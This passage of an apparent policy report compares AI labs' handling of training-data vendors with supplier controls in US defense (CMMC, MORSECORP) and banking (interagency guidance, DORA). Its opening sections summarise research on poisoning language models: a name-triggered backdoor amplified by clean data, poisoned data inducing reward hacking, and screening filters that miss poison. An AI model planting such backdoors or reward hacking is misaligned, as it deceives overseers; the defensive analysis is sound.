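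Of the experiments, this one least resembles a lab's situation. The networks were small, the tasks were games, and the attacker was a downloaded opponent, not a data vendor. But environments for language models can also contain simulated customers and colleagues whose reactions affect the score, and a supplier could in principle use them for the same kind of attack.

### Clean data can activate the poison

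A cautious lab might train a small test model on each delivery before mixing it with its other training data. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) showed in *Homeopathic Learning* that this check can fail. They told Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. This produced 5,000 lists with no German in them. A fresh copy of the model trained on those lists alone never answered in German. A copy trained on the same lists plus 100,000 clean ones, written for other users without the German instruction, answered 72 per cent of prompts from Michael in German and none from anyone else.

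Earlier research had shown that lists of numbers can pass a habit from one model to another when both start from the same base. The new finding is that clean data made the poisoning more effective. In the poisoned lists, the number task and the name Michael always appear together, so training can attach the habit to the number task, which never comes up in ordinary conversation. The clean lists show the same task without the habit, which leaves the name as the explanation.

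Clarke and colleagues offer a simple formula for L, the share of the habit that appears in conversation when the trigger is present:

L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + qn))

Here p is the number of poisoned examples, n is the number of clean ones, and q, from 0 to 1, measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c represent how hard it is for training to link the habit to the task and to the trigger. With the paper's illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give an L of 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 3 per cent. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples reduces the 30 to 0.015 and raises L to 76 per cent. The formula does not explain some results, such as why a second model learned the habit without any clean data after about 50,000 poisoned examples.

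The same thing happened when the researchers trained Qwen3-8B on a harmful habit, reward hacking. Each example came with an instruction to care only about passing the grading script. Under that instruction, 6.7 per cent of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, up from 4.3 per cent before training. When the researchers replaced four fifths of the examples with clean ones, the figure rose to 15.7 per cent. Under a normal instruction, the rate stayed near 4 per cent.

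One vendor's deliveries to a lab may share a template or turn of phrase that could serve as the trigger, while similar data from other vendors supplies the contrast. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing such patterns before mixing data from different sources, though they have not tested this. They used two small language models, an image classifier and poisoned data they made themselves, so the size of the effect in a frontier model is unknown. Anthropic also reported in October 2026, in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

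### Records, filters and restricted access

Banerjee and Aarne recommend several layers of defence, starting with provenance records that list each item's source and date, the model that generated it if it is synthetic, and every later change. A lab would also keep the data in storage that nobody can alter undetected and require more than one person to approve a modification. They call for extra scrutiny of data from outside suppliers such as Scale, but say that researchers still need to work out how a supplier could prove its data's integrity. In the meantime, contracts could require vendors to keep provenance records.

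Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) describes a similar best case, in which the lab tracks all its training data in a tamper-proof way, prevents anyone from swapping the finished model for another, and audits the model for hidden goals. The author suspected in January 2026 that frontier labs did only the last of these, but Forethought labels the piece a rough note.

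Signatures and provenance records make a supply chain more transparent, but they do not show that the resulting system behaves safely, as *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, also points out. Even a perfect record of which contractor wrote a grader and when does not show that the grader is correct. The record becomes more valuable after someone finds a fault in the grader, because the lab can then identify every model that learned from it.

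Access controls on a lab's storage stop people from changing a good file after delivery, but they don't protect against a file that was bad when it arrived. Banerjee and Aarne argue that an attacker generally needs insider access to poison post-training data, because most of it is private. But a vendor's contractor who writes tasks already has that access without entering the lab's systems.

The remaining safeguard is data auditing, but the IAPS report calculates that a filter that catches 99.9 per cent of poisoned text only forces the attacker to supply 1,000 times as much, which is still a tiny fraction of a very large model's training data. This argument is weaker for vendors than for the public web, because a vendor would have to supply 250,000 poisoned items instead of 250, or five months of purchases by a lab that buys 50,000 tasks a month. However, nobody has shown a filter that good.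 The screening models in *Malice in Agentland* caught between none and 69 per cent of the poison, depending on the model and the data. Banerjee and Aarne also cite an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which a screening model missed the poisoned items even when researchers gave it an exact description of the attack.

The problem is no easier to catch later, in the finished model. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a multi-year US intelligence research programme on backdoors. Methods that look for statistical oddities in a model's weights work best on small models and are much less effective on large ones. Methods that search for the input that triggers the backdoor did better but need a lot of computing power. Removing a backdoor completely without harming the model remains unsolved, so a lab that finds one may have to go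 back to a copy of the model saved before it was trained on the bad data.

The programme also found backdoors that nobody had planted. Models trained on ordinary data pick up false shortcuts, such as a link between cows and grass, and an attacker can exploit these much like deliberate triggers. A lab that finds a strange weakness may therefore not be able to tell whether its supplier was careless or malicious.

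A lab could reasonably tell vendors how it tests for broken graders but keep its tests for poisoned data to itself. An honest vendor will deliver better graders if it knows exactly how the lab checks them. A saboteur could use the same information to get past the checks, which is why both Forethought and IAPS suggest that labs limit who knows the details of their filters.

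## How does the US defense sector bind and check its suppliers?

The Pentagon has been writing security terms into its supply contracts for much longer than AI labs have been buying data, and it has far more suppliers to watch. Poireault (2026), in *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements for Defense Contractors*, gives the department's own estimate of 220,000 to 300,000 companies. For unclassified work, it has mostly let these companies report for themselves how well they comply. In July 2026 it suspended a plan to have independent assessors check many of them. (The Trump administration has renamed the Department of Defense the Department of War, so official documents use both names.)

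### What the contract requires

A contractor's duties depend on the information it holds. The Department of War uses two categories for sensitive but unclassified material. Federal contract information (FCI) is information that the government does not intend to publish and that it provides, or a company produces for it, under a contract. A delivery schedule is one example. Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is material that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to safeguard. Technical drawings of a military part often qualify as CUI.

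DFARS 252.204-7012, a contract clause in the Pentagon's supplement to the federal purchasing rules, covers the more sensitive unclassified material. It requires the contractor to protect the information with the measures in NIST SP 800-171, a standard from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. A contractor that keeps the information with an outside cloud provider must ensure the provider meets requirements equivalent to the Moderate level of FedRAMP, the government's programme for authorising cloud services. The contractor must also pass the clause on to subcontractors who will handle the information.

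The contractor must report a cyber incident to the Pentagon within 72 hours of discovering it. It must also submit any malicious software it isolates, keep images (complete copies) of the affected systems for at least 90 days, and give investigators access to more information or equipment on request.

If Mercor had held information of this kind and discovered its intruder on 30 March, the last day of the intrusion, its report would have been due on 2 April. Mercor wrote to the affected experts on 25 June, but a company can report a break-in before it knows whose data the intruder took. The duty to keep system images might have been more useful to the labs, because investigators could have compared the preserved task and grader files with older copies to see whether the intruder had changed any.

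### How the score works

Revision 2 of NIST SP 800-171, the version now in force, has 110 requirements. Many are technical, such as multi-factor authentication, which means users need a second proof of identity besides a password. Others require the company to screen staff before giving them access and to escort visitors. Assessors break the 110 requirements down into 320 smaller points to check. NIST wrote the standard to keep information confidential.

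A company starts with 110 points and subtracts 5, 3 or 1 for each requirement it has not met, depending on how much harm the gap could do. There are 44 requirements worth 5 points, 14 worth 3 and 51 worth 1. The remaining one, a written security plan for the system, has no points because nobody can score a company without it. A company that failed everything else would lose 220 + 42 + 51 = 313 points and end up at −203. (Two of the 5-point requirements cost only 3 points if the company has met them in part.)

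An environment startup of fifteen people would score 100 out of 110 if it had no multi-factor authentication (5 points lost), didn't screen its contractors (3), let people reuse old passwords (1) and didn't lock idle screens (1). Despite that high score, anyone who stole a password might be able to log in.

The Pentagon's certification scheme partly corrects for this. A company can get conditional approval with a score of 88, but only if its gaps are minor (with few exceptions, worth 1 point each), and it must close them within 180 days. The startup with 100 points would fail until it fixed its logins and screening. A company with fifteen 1-point gaps would score only 95 but could still get conditional approval, unless one of those gaps was on a short list of requirements that must be met before any approval.

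### The three levels of CMMC

Since 2017, the requirements have bound contractors that handle CUI. For years the government largely accepted contractors' own assurances that they complied, according to *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, from the think tank CSIS. In 2022 the Pentagon's inspector general reviewed ten research contractors and found all ten in violation, a result that is unlikely to be chance even in such a small sample.

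The Pentagon announced the first version of the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2019, as a scheme for checking compliance with requirements that mostly existed already. It simplified the scheme after complaints about cost and complexity, and finished the rules in 2024. CMMC has three levels.

| Level | What the company handles | Requirements | Who was to assess it | Who assesses it since July 2026 |
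|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | FCI | 15 basic ones | The company, every year | The company, every year |
| 2 | CUI | The 110 in NIST SP 800-171 | An accredited outside firm for many contracts, the company itself for others, every three years | The company, every three years |
| 3 | CUI in high-priority programmes | The 110 plus 24 stricter ones | The Pentagon's own assessors | Suspended |

At every level, the company must also affirm each year that it still complies. An outside assessor at Level 2 reads policies and technical records, interviews employees and tests selected measures. According to CSIS, the purpose is to find out whether the contractor has really put the measures in place.

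The first of the rollout's four phases began on 10 November 2025 and relied on self-assessment. Phase II, a year later, would have required outside assessments for many Level 2 contractors. Phase III would have added Level 3 in November 2027, and Phase IV would have extended the scheme to all covered contracts in November 2028. None of this applies to a data vendor that serves only commercial labs, although section 1513 of the 2026 defense act directs the Pentagon to develop a security framework for the AI it buys.

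### MORSECORP's missing 246 points

MORSECORP, a company in Cambridge, Massachusetts, had contracts with the Army and the Air Force. In January 2021 it reported a score of 104, which allows at most six unmet requirements that carry points. In July 2022 a consultant told the company that the correct score was −142. MORSECORP left the old score in the Pentagon's database until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it. The company admitted all this in a settlement, according to the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*.

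The consultant found that MORSECORP was failing 78 per cent of the standard, The Record reported, which is about 86 of the 110 requirements. The two findings fit together. A company has to lose 252 points to fall from 110 to −142, or about 2.9 for each of 86 gaps, which is close to the average weight of a requirement. MORSECORP's failures therefore can't all have been trivial. (The Record gives the bottom of the scale as −210, but the weights add up to the Justice Department's −203.)

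MORSECORP also admitted that for more than four years it used an outside company to host its email without ensuring that the host met the FedRAMP-equivalent standard or the Pentagon's rules on incident reporting and evidence. It had no consolidated written security plan for each of its systems until January 2021, the month it reported its score. The admitted facts do not include any theft of data.

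Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly makes a false claim for government money can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, so a contractor can't protect itself by never checking its own systems. An invoice may be a false claim if the company knows it has not met a security requirement in the contract and that requirement matters to the government, even if the goods arrive on time and work.

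The Justice Department treated MORSECORP's claims for payment from January 2018 to February 2023 as false or fraudulent, according to Alston & Bird's *DOJ Settles False Claims Act Case with MORSECORP over Cybersecurity Program*. That period began three years before the company reported its score, so the false score can't have been the whole basis of the case. But it made the case much easier to prove, because the government had the score in its own database, a consultant's report that contradicted it, and eleven months in which the company did not correct it. Crowell & Moring's *For Better or MORSE* calls this the first such settlement based on a failure to reassess and promptly update a score.

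The whistleblower who brought the case, Kevin Berich, was MORSECORP's head of security, according to Foley & Lardner's *Latest FCA Cybersecurity Settlement Shows Enforcement Remains a Priority Under Trump Administration*. The Act lets private people sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of what it recovers. Berich's share was $851,000, or 18.5 per cent.

The False Claims Act protects only government money, and AI labs have no equivalent. If a vendor lies about its security, a lab can sue for breach of contract or fraud, but the vendor's head of security gets no share of the damages for reporting the lie. A lab that wanted the same incentive would have to create it, for instance by rewarding people who report false statements by its suppliers.

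### What a certificate costs, and who can issue one

The Pentagon estimated that an initial outside assessment at Level 2 and the accompanying affirmation would cost a small company about $102,000. Around $31,000 would go to the assessors, and the rest would cover preparation, paperwork and staff time. An environment startup would have to sell about five simple website copies to pay for it.

The estimate leaves out the cost of meeting the 110 requirements. The Department of Defense's *CMMC FAQs* explain that the department does not count spending on existing contract duties as a cost of CMMC. This is reasonable accounting, since contractors have had to meet the requirements since 2017, but a company that never met them still has to pay to do so. It may need new login tools, encryption, a separate network for the protected information and someone to run them.

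The Small Business Administration (SBA), the government agency that supports small firms, estimated much higher costs. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports the SBA's estimates as $593,800 for a small firm that needs an outside assessment and about $388,600 for one that may assess itself. By these estimates, self-assessment costs about two thirds as much as certification, and the $31,000 assessor's fee is only about 5 per cent of the larger figure.

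The shortage of assessors was a more serious obstacle. CSIS counted 92 approved assessment firms and 633 certified assessors in late 2025. *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) put the number of firms at 103 by May 2026. The Pentagon expected roughly 80,000 companies to need an outside assessment. If those companies needed one every three years, the 103 firms would each have to complete about 259 assessments a year, or five a week.

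Payam Pourkhomami, who runs the IT company OSIbeyond, told Host six months before the deadline that roughly 1 per cent of the 100,000 companies that were supposed to have Level 2 certificates, or about 1,000, had obtained one. His figure is an outsider's estimate, but even if the true number were five times as high, most of the 100,000 would have been ineligible for the contracts Phase II covered unless the Pentagon granted many waivers.

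### The suspension of Phase II

On 13 July 2026 the Pentagon suspended CMMC Phase II and every later milestone. The Department of War's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) attributes the suspension to "prohibitive compliance costs and bureaucratic burdens" and says the scheme was pushing innovative companies out of defense work. The department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, and its head of acquisition, Michael Duffey, also said there were too few assessors for the more than 100,000 companies, according to Jenner & Block's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II*.

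The companies still have to meet the 110 requirements, report incidents within 72 hours, assess themselves and affirm the result. The Pentagon still carries out selected assessments. Ramish and Prince (2026) point out in *DOD's Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks* that the strict limits on unfinished work also remain, so the suspension removes the outside check but does not change the standard. The two lawyers think the legal risk may even rise, because more now depends on what companies say about themselves.

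A memo of 3 September made the suspension binding on contracting officers, who must remove requirements for outside assessments from open solicitations and existing contracts. Ramish and Prince noted in July that the Pentagon had not explained how companies should change their subcontractor agreements, some of which may still require a certificate that the Pentagon no longer asks for.

A task force had 60 days to review the scheme. The Pentagon issued a request for information on the day of the suspension, with answers due by 14 August. It asked which measures reduce risk most and how self-attestation might serve as the basis of a new system. It also asked whether self-assessments had led companies to a more dynamic approach to security or were "performed only for compliance purposes", according to an excerpt published by the SBA Office of Advocacy.

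Davies said in September that the Pentagon had received more than 1,100 responses, totalling over 10,000 pages, and that staff were reading them without AI. *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (Harper, 2026) reports that more than half of the respondents favoured the pause and some degree of reform. Many of them were companies that would have had to pay for assessments, so their support is not surprising.

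Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) made the task force's ideas public in October. Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause*, a summary by a company that sells CMMC services, lists clearer guidance for assessors, better marking of CUI, credit for work done under other security standards, different deadlines for closing gaps and a move to Revision 3 of the NIST standard. The task force also discussed restarting Phase II in a narrower form. By 30 October the Pentagon had not approved any of these ideas or set a new date.

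### Was the pause a good idea?

Small companies had good reason to complain. A company seeking its first defense contract would have had to pay for new systems and an assessment before it could compete, while established rivals already had both. Prime contractors, which deal directly with the Pentagon, were demanding Level 2 from small subcontractors whose work did not require any CUI, in case the primes had to share some with them later. The Pentagon's own labels added to the confusion. Davies's office acknowledged that respondents had complained about "inconsistent" marking of CUI, and a company that can't tell which files are protected may have to secure everything.

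Universities with defense contracts also asked for more flexible requirements and easier access to the Pentagon's compliance experts (Cummings, 2026, *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review*).

Davies also criticized the scheme more broadly, saying "Compliance doesn't equal security," because an assessment shows a company's position on one day while the threats keep changing. But the same is true of the self-assessment every three years that remains. Her stronger criticism is that CMMC protects data but does not cover keeping a production line running during an attack, even though the Pentagon depends on what its suppliers make. A lab that used the scheme for its data vendors would have a similar gap, because the scheme would protect the lab's instructions but not test the tasks and graders the vendors send back.

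Opponents of the pause say that the Pentagon already tried trusting contractors and that this failed. The Cyber AB, which accredits the assessors, wrote that "there is absolutely no substitute for third-party verification". It has an obvious interest in requiring assessments, as does Eric Rockwell, who runs an assessment firm. He told Alspach (2026), in *CMMC*, that before the scheme "everybody was falsely reporting a perfect score". He was surely exaggerating, but the inspector general, who has no such interest, found violations at all ten contractors reviewed. Katie Arrington, a former chief information officer at the Pentagon, also opposed loosening the standard, in *CMMC Works. Now let’s sharpen it* (Arrington, 2026).

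The cost argument against outside assessments is weaker than it looks because critics often include the larger cost of security that companies were already required to have. According to Hive Systems, respondents frequently complained about software licences, specialised systems, documentation and uncertainty over what needed protection. Some also named assessment fees, but suspending the assessments doesn't reduce the other costs. The pause saves some money for a contractor that has met the 110 requirements, but it saves much more for one that has falsely claimed to meet them, because that contractor can also put off the missing security work.

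The shortage of assessors was a better reason to delay, since they could not have completed 80,000 assessments in time. The Pentagon could have granted waivers, but the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, had warned that relying on them would undermine the scheme's purpose. It could also have started with the companies that hold the most sensitive information and added others as the number of assessors grew. CSIS suggests loans or grants to help small companies with the initial cost. Rockwell suggests exempting some small firms from the higher level if they keep no digital CUI, and making large contractors control what they share. These measures would have relieved much of the burden while keeping some outside checks.

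### Owners and staff in classified work

The Pentagon is much stricter about classified information. To handle it, a company needs a government agency or an already cleared contractor as a sponsor. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency then examines the company, its senior managers and its owners.

The agency looks for foreign ownership, control or influence. A company is considered to be under it if a foreign interest has the power, even if unused, to direct the company's decisions in a way that could expose classified information or harm classified work. The standard disclosure form has long covered foreign shareholders with 5 per cent or more, foreign directors, foreign debts, and any single foreign customer that provides at least 5 per cent of revenue. Chinese labs provided about 2 per cent of Mercor's second-quarter revenue, which would have fallen below the customer threshold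 even if all of it had come from one lab.

A company with a foreign owner can still be cleared for classified work. If the foreign shareholder has a small stake and no right to a board seat, a formal board resolution to keep the shareholder away from classified work may be enough. If the shareholder has a board seat but no control, the company signs an agreement that limits what the shareholder's representative can see and do. A foreign parent that controls the company may keep a say in running the business, but approved American directors must oversee security, and access to the most sensitive secrets can require a further government decision. The strictest arrangements are the proxy agreement and the voting trust, under which cleared US citizens with no previous ties to the owner run the company. The owner still receives the profits and has a say in a few major decisions, such as selling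 the business.

A cleared company also has to tell the government when it begins negotiating a sale to a foreign buyer. This gives the government time to impose conditions or move its work before the ownership changes. Scale's customers had no right to such notice when Meta bought 49 per cent of the company. The defense rule would not have helped them, because Meta is American, but a lab could write a contract term requiring similar notice of a sale to a competitor. In 2019 Congress told the Pentagon to extend ownership checks to many unclassified contracts worth more than $5 million.

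The rules for staff differ just as much between classified information and CUI. A person who handles classified information normally has to be a US citizen, pass a background investigation and sign a non-disclosure agreement. The government keeps checking records for new problems after it grants the clearance. The employer must run a programme to detect insider threats and report troubling information about its cleared staff. For CUI, NIST SP 800-171 requires a company only to screen people before giving them access and to protect the information when they leave or change jobs. It doesn't specify how thorough the screening should be, although export-control law separately keeps foreigners from accessing much military technical data.

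In the US defense sector, even a person with a clearance may see only the secrets their current work requires, a rule known as need-to-know. A lab can apply this rule without investigating anyone, which matters because nobody is going to run full background investigations on Mercor's five million experts. Need-to-know would have prevented the kind of contractor access that reportedly exposed Claude Mythos Preview.

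## How do banks and their regulators control suppliers?

A bank may hire another company to do almost any part of its work, but it remains responsible for the result. If a supplier loses customers' records or breaks a consumer-protection law while working for the bank, regulators can punish the bank. The main American text on the subject is the Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC's *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships* (2023), which applies this principle throughout. The Federal Reserve is the central bank, the FDIC insures deposits, and the OCC supervises national banks.

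In defense, the Pentagon both buys from suppliers and writes the rules for them. In banking, the bank oversees the supplier, and an examiner can ask the bank how it chose the supplier and what it has done to check on the supplier since. No comparable examiner reviews how AI labs manage their data vendors.

### Five stages, from planning to exit

The guidance divides a supplier relationship into planning, due diligence, contract negotiation, ongoing monitoring and termination, according to Reg Report's *Guidance for risk management in third-party relationships issued by agencies* (2023). Suppose a bank wants an outside company to collect the monthly payments on its home loans. During planning, the bank works out whether to outsource the job, what customer data the company would hold and how the bank could take the work back. During due diligence, it investigates the candidates' finances, experience,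 security, insurance and use of subcontractors before signing anything.

The contract then sets performance targets, confidentiality rules and the grounds for ending the deal. It should also let the bank audit the supplier and require it to fix any problems the audit finds. During the relationship, the bank reads the supplier's reports, tests its controls and watches for changes in its finances. When the relationship ends, the bank moves the work elsewhere, cuts off the supplier's access and makes sure the supplier returns or destroys the data.

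The guidance is not binding, but examiners review the same topics in their regular inspections. They also check the supplier's actual work, which the ABA Banking Journal (2023) calls transaction testing. For the loan company, an examiner might pull fifty customer accounts and recalculate the late fees. A CMMC assessor doesn't do this. A lab could use the banking method by drawing fifty tasks from a vendor's delivery and trying to cheat on each one.

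Michelle Bowman, a Federal Reserve governor, refused to support the 2023 guidance, pointing out that the Fed's older guidance had come with practical aids.

### The law that lets examiners visit suppliers

Regulators can examine some suppliers directly instead of relying on what a bank knows about them. The Bank Service Company Act of 1962 covers services such as bookkeeping, posting deposits and preparing statements. When an outside company performs these services for a bank, regulators may examine the work as if the bank were doing it on its own premises. The bank must notify its regulator within 30 days of signing the contract or of the work starting, whichever comes first. Regulators jointly examine the most important technology suppliers and share part of each report with the supplier's client banks.

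In late 2025, the OCC considered giving banks better access to those reports and creating a public database of suppliers' performance and a registry of contract terms, according to American Banker's *OCC simplifies AML rules, explores 'anticompetitive' cores*.

A separate rule from 2021 requires banks to tell their regulators about a serious computer incident within 36 hours. A supplier must warn its bank customers as soon as possible if an incident has disrupted, or probably will disrupt, its service for four hours or more. A theft like the one at Mercor might not require a warning, because an intruder can copy files without interrupting service.

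### Morgan Stanley's old hard drives

In 2016 Morgan Stanley closed two American data centres used by its wealth-management business. To get rid of the equipment, it hired a moving company with no expertise in destroying data. The company sold thousands of devices that still held customers' personal information, and the devices ended up in an online auction, according to Fortune's *Morgan Stanley fined $35 million after customer data auctioned off online* (2022). The devices had encryption software, but nobody had switched it on.

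In 2017 an IT consultant in Oklahoma emailed Morgan Stanley to say that he had bought hard drives with the bank's data on them, and that it should at least be getting proof of destruction from its vendors. Morgan Stanley recovered some of the devices, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investment firms, found that the vast majority were still missing.

The OCC (2020) fined two Morgan Stanley banks $60 million over how they retired data centre hardware. It found that they had not properly assessed the risks of the work, investigated the vendor before hiring it, monitored its work or kept an inventory of the customer data on the devices. Finextra's *Morgan Stanley fined $60m over data centre decommissioning failures* reports that the OCC found similar problems with vendors in 2019, when the banks retired other equipment.

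The SEC added a $35 million penalty in September 2022. Morgan Stanley also agreed to pay $60 million to settle a customer lawsuit but denied wrongdoing. S&P Global reports that the settlement offered customers at least two years of fraud insurance and up to $10,000 each for out-of-pocket losses. Six states collected another $6.5 million in 2023. The total of about $161 million is a little more than Morgan Stanley's average daily revenue in 2020, when it took in about $48 billion.

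The bank said in 2020 that it did not believe anyone had accessed or misused client information. It could not have known this, because most of the devices were missing and one buyer had already reported finding data on his. If the bank had kept basic records, listing every device that held data and requiring a destruction receipt for each, it would have noticed within weeks that receipts were missing.

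AI labs face a similar but less visible problem after leaving a data supplier. When Google and OpenAI stopped working with Scale, Scale presumably still held years of their instructions and rubrics, and nobody outside those companies knows what happened to the files.

### American regulators propose looser guidance

The agencies now want to replace the 2023 guidance. In May 2026 an executive order directed the government to remove barriers for financial technology companies. The same month, the Consumer Bankers Association's *Joint Trade TPRM Roundtable* (2026) proposed reforms on behalf of several trade groups, though it generally supported the structure of the 2023 guidance. In August the OCC and FDIC told their examiners to concentrate on material financial risks (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*). The agencies proposed the new guidance on 11 September.

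Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) compares the proposal with the 2023 guidance. The proposal drops the lists of factors to consider in contracts and monitoring. It also replaces the category of "critical activities", which get stricter oversight under the 2023 guidance, with a focus on "higher-risk" relationships, meaning those whose disruption could cause a non-trivial breach of the law or materially harm the bank's finances. Examiners would give weight to a bank's "reasonable judgment" about its own risks, but banks would still be liable for what their suppliers do when carrying out regulated banking work.

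The agencies reasonably complain that the old text's long lists encourage box-ticking. Banks have also read the text as a warning against new suppliers. Under the proposal, a bank could accept a supplier that has a short history or doesn't allow site visits, if other factors made up for it. A startup with fifteen employees that builds training environments would need the same flexibility from an AI lab.

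Banks would also no longer need an inventory of every supplier and could leave out low-risk ones, such as those that provide office support. The Morgan Stanley case makes this change look less wise. A bank might treat a moving company as office support, leave it off the list, and never check what data was on the machines it moved. The definition of higher risk also has a gap, because it depends on what happens if a relationship is "disrupted", and a supplier can leak data or deliver faulty work for years without any disruption.

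The 2023 guidance remains in place for now. The agencies extended the comment deadline from 16 November to 16 December, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). The Fed is consulting on a separate guide for small community banks, which partly addresses Bowman's complaint.

On the day of the proposal, the agencies also issued a statement on supervising core providers, the companies that run a bank's central record of accounts and payments. The agencies said these firms sometimes give banks little transparency and can disrupt due diligence (Campbell, 2026, *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers*). A small bank can't do much about this because it has little bargaining power over a supplier it can't replace (PYMNTS, 2026, *Community Banks’ Biggest Third-Party Risk Is the Vendor They Can’t Replace*).

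### What DORA puts in the contract

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has been binding on banks, insurers and most other financial firms since January 2025. Each firm must keep a register of all its contracts for technology services and make it available to its regulator. In the register, the firm must mark the contracts that support critical or important functions, meaning functions whose failure would seriously harm its finances, services or compliance with the law.

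A register of contracts has an obvious limit. Mercor might well have left LiteLLM off a register like this, because the library is free.

Article 30 of DORA sets out what the contracts must contain.

| Subject | Every technology contract | Added for critical or important functions |
|---|---|---|
| Service | A full description and agreed service levels | Precise targets, and notice of anything that could seriously affect them |
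| Data | Its location, its protection, and its return in a usable form if the supplier fails | No separate term |
| Incidents | Help from the supplier, free or at a price agreed in advance | Contingency plans that the supplier has tested |
| Inspection | Cooperation with regulators | Unrestricted access, inspection and audit by the firm, its chosen auditor and the regulator |
| Security testing | No separate term | Cooperation in threat-led penetration tests |
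| Exit | Termination rights and minimum notice periods | A transition period in which the supplier keeps working |

Under DORA, the right to audit applies only to the more important contracts. Even then, the bank and the supplier can agree on another form of assurance if an audit would affect the rights of the supplier's other customers. DORA has separate rules for subcontractors.

The incident term is useful because a customer in the middle of a breach is in a weak position to negotiate the cost of help. The data term covers integrity as well as confidentiality, so a similar clause in a lab's contract would require a vendor to protect stored graders from tampering.

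### Attacks on live systems

DORA also requires financial firms selected by regulators, mostly large ones, to undergo a threat-led penetration test at least every three years. Specialists first study who would plausibly attack the firm and how. A "red team" of testers then imitates those attackers against the firm's live systems for at least 12 weeks, and only a small group inside the firm knows about it. Afterwards, the testers and the firm's defenders review the test together, and the firm plans its repairs. The regulator confirms that the test followed the rules.

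A supplier that runs one of the systems being tested has to take part in the test. If taking part could endanger its other customers, the supplier may hire an outside tester itself and let several financial firms share the test.

A red team can test whether anyone would notice an intruder copying files for six days, which a questionnaire can't show. A lab could also give the team a different goal, such as changing one grader at a vendor without anyone noticing. That would be closer to the labs' particular problem than stealing a customer database.

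### Regulators oversee the biggest suppliers directly

Many financial firms rely on the same few cloud companies, and no customer can see how much the others depend on them. DORA therefore gives the EU's three financial authorities, for banking, insurance and markets, direct oversight of critical suppliers. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains that the authorities first collected the registers of contracts, then assessed the suppliers and gave the likely candidates a chance to object.

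The authorities base their choice on how much damage a supplier's failure would do to financial services, how important its customers are, how much those customers' critical functions depend on it and how hard it would be to replace.

On 18 November 2025 the European Supervisory Authorities named 19 companies as critical ICT third-party providers under DORA. They include Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle, SAP and Deutsche Telekom, according to PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers*. TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA* adds that the list covers data-centre operators and specialist financial technology firms.

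One of the three authorities takes the lead for each supplier. It can demand documents, inspect premises and recommend changes. If a supplier withholds information or obstructs an inspection, the authority can impose a daily penalty of up to 1 per cent of the supplier's average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. A supplier with a turnover of €36.5 billion a year, or €100 million a day, could owe €1 million a day and about €180 million in all, which is about half a per cent of its annual turnover.

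A supplier has 60 days to accept a recommendation from the authority or explain why it won't. The authority can't fine a supplier for not following a recommendation, but it can publicise a refusal or a poor explanation. As a last resort, national regulators can make financial firms suspend or end their use of the service. Forcing banks off a major cloud would cause the disruption DORA is meant to prevent, so suppliers may doubt that regulators would do it.

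No penalties appear to be publicly known so far. Outsiders may not hear about recommendations that suppliers accept, so the lack of news is weak evidence of how well the oversight works.

Britain took longer to begin. Its regime for critical third parties came into force on 1 January 2025, but despite lawmakers' warnings, no company had been designated when MLex's *UK 'critical third parties' regime to mark one year* appeared shortly before the first anniversary. The Treasury named Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle on 10 July 2026. The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority have overseen them jointly since 13 July, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). All four companies are also on the EU's list.

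The British regulators can set and enforce rules, gather information and investigate (HM Treasury, 2024). Unlike the EU authorities, they can give a supplier binding orders, but they can't fine it. They can censure it publicly or restrict the services it sells to financial firms. The suppliers that AI labs share, such as Mercor and Irregular, have no such overseer.

### Sharing one inspection

Banks can also pool their audits without waiting for a regulator. Several banks agree on what to inspect, appoint one team and visit the supplier together. Each bank then gets the findings and decides what they mean for its own use of the service. EU guidelines have allowed this since 2019, and the Collaborative Cloud Audit Group, a group of European financial firms, has audited large cloud companies this way.

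If 30 banks use the same supplier, they can replace 30 separate audits with one pooled audit and spend some of the savings on better specialists. The audit team can check what the banks share, such as the supplier's buildings, staff screening and central systems, but not whether each bank has set up its own account safely.

A 2021 draft of the American guidance let banks share the work of managing a common supplier but kept each bank accountable, according to American Banker's *Regulators propose joint guidance on managing third-party risk*.

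The FDIC is working with trade groups on a body that would help certify suppliers to banks, as Clark Hill's *The FDIC Looks to Establish Standards-Setting Body for Bank-Third Party Partnerships* (2026) describes. Under the plan in *Banking Innovation Standards Development Organization* (2026), certification would be voluntary, and banks could still hire uncertified suppliers. Certification would supplement a bank's own checks but not replace them.

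Rival labs could share one audit of a data vendor's logins, monitoring and staff screening. They would probably have to hire an outside firm to do it, because no lab would want a competitor's auditors to see its rubrics.

### JPMorgan's letter to its suppliers

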